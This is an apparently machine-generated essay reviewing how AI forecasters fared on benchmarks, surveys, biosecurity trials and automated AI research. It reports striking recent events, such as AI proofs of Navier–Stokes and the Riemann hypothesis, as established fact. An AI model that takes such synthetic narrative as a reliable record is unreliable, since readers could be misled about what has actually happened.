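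His warning about moving the goalposts has support too. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark, saying that "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution, because no solution to it could have been publishable on its own. Both decisions may have been correct, and Epoch AI explained them openly, but the current list no longer shows these early AI successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes a similar complaint from Bloom, that some of his colleagues had become dismissive of all Erdős problems after AI solved a few that "turned out to be quite simple".

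Even an expert who reads the finished proof can misjudge how hard it was to find. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on extra attempts at the 68 problems, with larger budgets, and GPT-6 Astra solved five of them in total.

| Problem | Date, where given | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Bloom's view of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Elementary |
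| 126 | | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Elementary and reasonably short |
| 1 | 1931 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Uses linear algebra |
| 548 | 1962 | 1 of 3 | $363 | "Surprisingly short and elegant" |
| 571 | | 1 of 3 | $617 | The most difficult of the five |

Problem 548 is the conjecture that any network with enough links must contain every possible tree (a network without loops) of a given size. An outline of the proof takes about a paragraph, and anyone who reads it could decide that the problem had been easy. But people had failed to find the proof for 64 years, and the model found it in only one of three attempts. Bloom's opinion of problem 571 fits the cost better. The success rates and costs are a more useful record because they will stay the same however obvious the proofs come to seem.

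Judgements of an AI result are more reliable when the judges set their criteria before seeing it. When Epoch AI launched Open Problems, it listed the circumstances in which an AI solution would impress it less, such as an overlooked earlier result that already contained most of the solution, or a month of supercomputer time spent on a plain search. Anyone who dismisses a solution for a reason not on the list is adding a criterion after seeing the result.

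## Forecasts recorded in advance and later scored

Fixing a list of forecasting questions in advance helps prevent selection bias, much as setting criteria before a result makes it harder for judges to change their standards afterwards. Famous forecasts are a biased sample. People remember Musk's promise that a Tesla would drive itself across the country because it was bold and it failed. They are less likely to remember an engineer who said that year that it might take a while, and a forecast of "not for decades" may take decades to check.

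If forecasters make 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and 900 come true, their confidence was justified. A writer who collects only the 100 failures could still present them as examples of expert overconfidence. Readers would need to know about the 900 successes to see that the forecasters were good.

People can't reliably reconstruct their own forecasting records from memory either. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had the impression that she used to underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its practical usefulness. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had not registered clear predictions in those years, "so it's hard to say". Her registered predictions for 2025 were too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

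### The same survey, six years apart

In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 milestones, including the translation tasks, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. He judged that 10 had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected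 everything 1.5 times sooner.

The researchers were about right on the overall pace, but it is less clear that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. Levermore's method also penalised the researchers a little by rounding their probabilities down. When he shuffled their dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they probably knew something about the order, but he shuffled them only once.

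Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk in 2023, also thought the 2016 forecasts had done well, with six dates too early and six too late. He then scored the second survey, which Grace ran in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. All nine milestones he counted as achieved had come earlier than the median forecast, and eight had come so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers didn't expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

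Alexander suspected that the researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of a date. The forecast date for the median milestone was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had kept to fixed dates, and it would have been six years later if they had always named the same number of years. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "about six years away" was a good answer in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

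The answers also changed with Grace's wording, more than they would have if the researchers had held settled views. The median forecast was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 for machines doing so in every occupation. When she asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of producing a top-40 song, researchers said ten years, but when she asked for the probability of this within ten years, the median was 27.5%.

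The scorers also had to make judgement calls. Levermore did not count high marks for a school essay as achieved in February 2023, but Alexander did. Alexander counted human-level speech transcription as achieved when he scored the 2016 forecasts, but not when he scored the 2022 ones. These differences are too small to change either verdict.

A bigger limitation is that nobody could yet score the distant forecasts in 2023. The first survey looked very accurate after six years, but its forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066, which was forty years too late. The 2022 group's forecast was 2037, still about a decade too late.

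### Benchmarks that jumped

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems that his research group had created. The forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years.

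| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school, university and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (recognising pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic. AI nearly reached that score three years early.

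The prizes were small, roughly $80 per person per benchmark, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model its developers published on June 30, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have looked too optimistic, so judging a forecast by the result on a single date can be misleading when progress comes in jumps.

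Steinhardt registered forecasts for 2023, along with his reasons, and scored them in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within what he had expected. He had imagined gains on MATH totaling about 14 points from sources such as larger models and better prompting, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of the sources he had listed did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data too.

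The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that their median forecast, 72.5%, was lower than he would expect from simply combining two systems that already existed.

Based on conversations in 2022, Steinhardt thought AI experts underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. In 2023 he found that experts who registered forecasts had done better than the generalists. People may think harder about a forecast that could win a prize than about a casual remark, but experts who register forecasts are also more likely to be good at forecasting. Some of the best-informed people don't take part. One forecaster commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

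### The average can hide two errors

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole were not biased towards fast or slow progress.

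Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI. Several questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the biggest errors on computing came from graphics-chip prices that rose during the pandemic. The underestimates on benchmarks are more relevant and are consistent with Steinhardt's results.

People have also disputed the accuracy of Metaculus forecasts about AI. Alexander cited an analysis of yes-or-no questions in which forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. Metaculus rejected a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, replying that they clearly beat simple baselines and that the claim partly depended on a small subset of questions. AI does seem harder to forecast than most topics on the site, though the site may also have chosen harder questions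 about AI.

### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

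The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

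On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four, but the domain experts were still clearly less surprised. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. The best score passed that level in 2023.

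In the same tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI progress were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Making every technology forecast more optimistic to correct for the AI errors would have made these forecasts worse.

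Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple methods do well on those. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat continuing the trend.

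The tournament also gave no basis for deciding whose long-range views to trust, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how much danger they expected by 2100.

### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Most worked or studied in AI but had no more than five years' experience. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers in Grace's surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

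| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

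These forecasts were good, considering how far some of the scores had to rise. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, though people who answered late had an easier task because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was open. On Cybench, many of those who gave reasons argued that the tasks were hard or that companies would not want to publish high scores, instead of extending the existing trend.

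On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters overestimated the scores. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too high. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Some people in the survey had reasoned that scores rise quickly once they begin to climb, which is often true but doesn't help predict where they will stop.

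The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI, when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the right figure, which was the high end of what forecasters thought normal, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

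People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark scores could not show which group was right about the longer term.

### Scoring before the deadline

In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, including one for METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks. The longest then on record was 4 hours 49 minutes. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She thought the pace might have picked up, so she forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

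In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast was already much too low. METR, where she had since started work, had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them.

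She had also described ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She checked these forecasts on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Task she thought likely | August | Task she thought unlikely | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
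| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of more than ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
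| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Mathematics done, writing doubtful |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by December. By mid-August, about 60% of the way through the period, it had managed four, counting the story game and the mathematics paper.

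Scoring forecasts before their deadline tends to make progress look ahead of schedule, though. In August she could see that a forecast had been too cautious if the task was already done, but she couldn't yet see that one had been too optimistic. This bias doesn't explain the mathematics result, where AI did something she had given only a 20% chance of happening that year, but it means her overall figure could still fall.

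### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10%, 20% and 60%. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter below 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

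Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within 12 to 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. These forecasters also pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and rising FrontierMath scores. They argued that computers can check mathematics and that some of the problems might suit a machine that can explore numerical examples. They mostly expected improved versions of existing models to be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human help.

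Forecasters who gave low probabilities thought Olympiad medals were poor evidence that AI could solve a Millennium problem. As one mathematician wrote, a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. These forecasters thought that a solution would need new concepts and that current models could only recombine old ones. Some doubted that developers could train a model to surpass experts, since training depends on problems whose answers can be rewarded.

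They also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. At that rate, there is an 18% chance of at least one more solution within five years, whoever finds it. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose driverless-taxi forecast was much lower than the experts', thought 25 years was the wrong period, because the problems had existed for about 100 years on average. One solution among seven problems open for a century each is a rate of one per 700 problem-years, which gives about a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved within five years. The estimate depended heavily on when the counting started, and neither calculation allowed for AI.

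Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the biggest influence on his forecast was how seriously to take Hassabis. He also kept Moravec's paradox in mind, to avoid giving too much weight to how hard a problem is for people.

Less than a year after the panel answered, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis had named roughly the right date, though a rival company reached the milestone. His accuracy doesn't justify trusting executives' forecasts in general, since none of the eighteen self-driving forecasts on Brooks's list had come true by its deadline. The forecasters who gave high odds also had some better reasons than executives' predictions, such as the ease of checking mathematics, and these have held up well.

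The panel's question has not resolved, however, because its rules require the Clay institute to declare the problem solved. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Neither proof can therefore qualify before autumn 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no".

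This produces some odd scores. For 2027, the median expert's 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004, so both forecasts will look excellent and Mayland's will look better. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a proof by then, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.96, and the expert would have beaten Mayland. Mayland was right about the question he was asked, but he had lowered his 2027 forecast because of its rules, so his 2% was not a judgement of how hard the problem was for AI.

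The 2030 forecasts could resolve "yes" or "no". The institute took seven years to accept the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. If it takes seven years again, it will accept these proofs in 2033, and the official answer for 2030 will also be "no".

Forecasters could have given low probabilities because of the waiting period rather than doubts about AI. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) helps separate these reasons because it required an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but no two-year wait. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. Journal review does not take nine years, so they expected the mathematics itself to take much longer. On another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in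 late 2025, but that forecast was about who would solve the next problem, not when.

The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's first three tiers, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

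### Which tasks, and whether the trend would have helped

Forecasters have most often underestimated AI on tasks that a computer can mark or that have a fixed set of correct answers, such as contest mathematics, exams, security contests and formal proofs. They have more often overestimated its performance on physical tasks, its resistance to deliberate trickery, and the attention it would get from researchers and the public. Levermore noticed a similar split in 2023, with progress on text and code ahead of the 2016 forecasts and progress on games and robots behind them. There are exceptions, since forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and badly underestimated revenue.

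People who write forecasting questions prefer tasks that are easy to specify, because somebody has to score the answers. Cotra pointed out that she had chosen her tasks partly for this reason and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. So when a survey finds that forecasters underestimated AI, part of the reason may be that surveys favor these tasks.

Extending the trend would have helped many of these forecasters. In the 2022 tournament it did at least as well as the participants, and it would have raised the low forecasts for Cybench. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own predictions for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He was most accurate in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate numbers, and did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

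But extending a trend requires past results, and in 2021 MATH was so new that forecasters had almost none. The score then went from about 7% to 50% in a single step. Trends also speed up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made in April and May 2026 of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Doubling every seven months, the rate METR had reported in 2025, would take the record from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by December 31. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, so the panel had in effect extended the old trend. This was a sensible method, but the forecasts were about to prove too low. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

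It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration is real, because the measurements have changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Forecasters often assume that AI improves with the computing power used to train it, but only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a METR time horizon. Of 71 substantive measurements in the record, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. Because these share tasks and methods, an error in the method would affect all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

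METR also revised its test, and the audit compared the two scales using the seven systems that had results on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would therefore appear to double about every 5.8 months on the new scale, even if AI systems had improved at the same rate. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.02, which is hardly any change, to 1.39. The audit estimated that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would require about 31 systems with results on both versions.

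## What the record implies for forecasts of dangerous capabilities

When forecasters expected driverless cars too soon, investors bore most of the losses. Mistakes about dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could enable large-scale harm, could do far more damage. People will be unprepared if a capability arrives earlier than forecast, and they may commit to the wrong precautions if it arrives later. In biology, forecasters have already made both kinds of error about AI models of the same generation.

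### A written test and a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most said after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then tested models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

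Someone who gets good advice from o3 still has to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models, including o3, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff checking the results didn't know who had used AI.

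Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
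| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists knew the work best and overestimated the beginners most, perhaps for the same reason that people who have seen the answer to an anagram think it is easy. But the virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The differences between groups are uncertain because there were so few virologists.

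If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million, so the 27% forecast was clearly wrong. The trial is much weaker evidence about uplift, the improvement from having AI. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling the superforecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

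They also found signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. After seeing the data, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial's results only partly support the claim that advice on a screen can't replace practice at a bench, though that claim now seems obvious. People had made the argument before the trial, and experts disagreed about how much it mattered. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group managed it. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a problem with the advice rather than a lack of practice.

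Participants who used AI became less convinced during the trial that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, kept believing that AI was helping them. This may be because beginners can tell that something went wrong when their cells die, whereas developers who work more slowly with AI still end up with working code.

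Some other studies don't fit a simple contrast between written and physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with AI. But in a RAND study with 45 participants, described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), teams with AI did not write significantly better plans for a biological attack than teams with only the internet. The RAND teams used older models, so improvements in the models may matter as much as the kind of work.

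### What the forecasters did with the news

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

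That is a small change for such a large surprise, but it may be reasonable, because few outbreaks would begin with a beginner who followed instructions for eight weeks, and even a perfect forecast of the trial would leave most of the risk unexplained. The 15 people who predicted the trial best started with a lower median, 0.18%, and moved to 0.10%.

The initial estimate of 0.3% is harder to explain. The experts in the earlier survey had also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, so if the new forecasters had agreed with the earlier ones, they should have started near 1.5%. They may have disagreed, or not have heard about o3. A milestone may also look more alarming in advance than after AI has passed it and nothing terrible has happened.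 Nobody asked the same people both times, so these explanations are hard to separate.

The forecasters expected the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI if repeated in 2026, and 11% if repeated in 2030. Half of their estimates for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a range about as wide as the 1.3 percentage points that one extra success adds in a group of 77. Their median had just been five times too high, and they now agreed closely on a number near the last result. They said a large effect would change their minds. If a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

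### Security contests and company risk levels

Respondents to AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 underestimated AI in computer security. They forecast a best score of 62% on the Cybench contests by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 82%. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models, which it graded as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
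|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise create a biological or similar threat. The laboratory trial casts doubt on that conclusion, although OpenAI's newest model at the end of 2025 was more recent than those in the trial. A company can raise a risk level without evidence of real uplift. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Forecasts of a company's rating therefore depend on how cautious the company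 will be as well as on what its models can do. The persuasion question shows another weakness of such forecasts, which is that a company can remove the scale it set.

The cyber rating kept rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had revised its framework since 2024, so the levels may not mean quite the same thing, but the 2024 survey had no question about the "critical" level.

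### Automated AI research

An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to prepare for every other danger. Nobody knows yet how hard this milestone is, so current judgements are worth recording before the outcome makes some of them seem obviously wrong.

OpenAI set two targets in 2025, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6 it announced that it had met the first. By "intern" it meant an AI that works on clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, and some of those pieces would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for such intervention, and OpenAI both wrote the definition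 and judged whether the system met it.

OpenAI also calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI warned that its figures were preliminary and that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as they did.

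OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) provided more useful figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to decide which attempts had succeeded and left out those with unclear outcomes, which probably favours work that is easy to check. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks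 as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to pick tasks that suit agents.

Even a high success rate might speed up research only a little. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

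Epoch AI tested one of those harder tasks, inventing a new method. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to improve on a strong existing training method. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. After adjusting for a slowdown in training, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable produced no real improvement. Two newer models that seemed to have memorised the human paper still did not fully match its results.

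Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", though they thought progress had been exceptionally fast. They used only one paper, and others might have needed many attempts at a technique that took its inventors a few. The newest models have some of the same weaknesses in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

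### A forecast revised in three months

A month after Epoch AI's verdict, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a very different one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All its forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

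The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI.

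Lifland and colleagues combined the two figures. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

The group then extended recent trends in several ways, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

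The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from the same recent acceleration. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI accounts for the same 80% of the speed-up, its effect alone would be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5. METR said the 80% was a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. One of the group's methods relied on workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and METR's survey earlier in the year had found that some people exaggerate.

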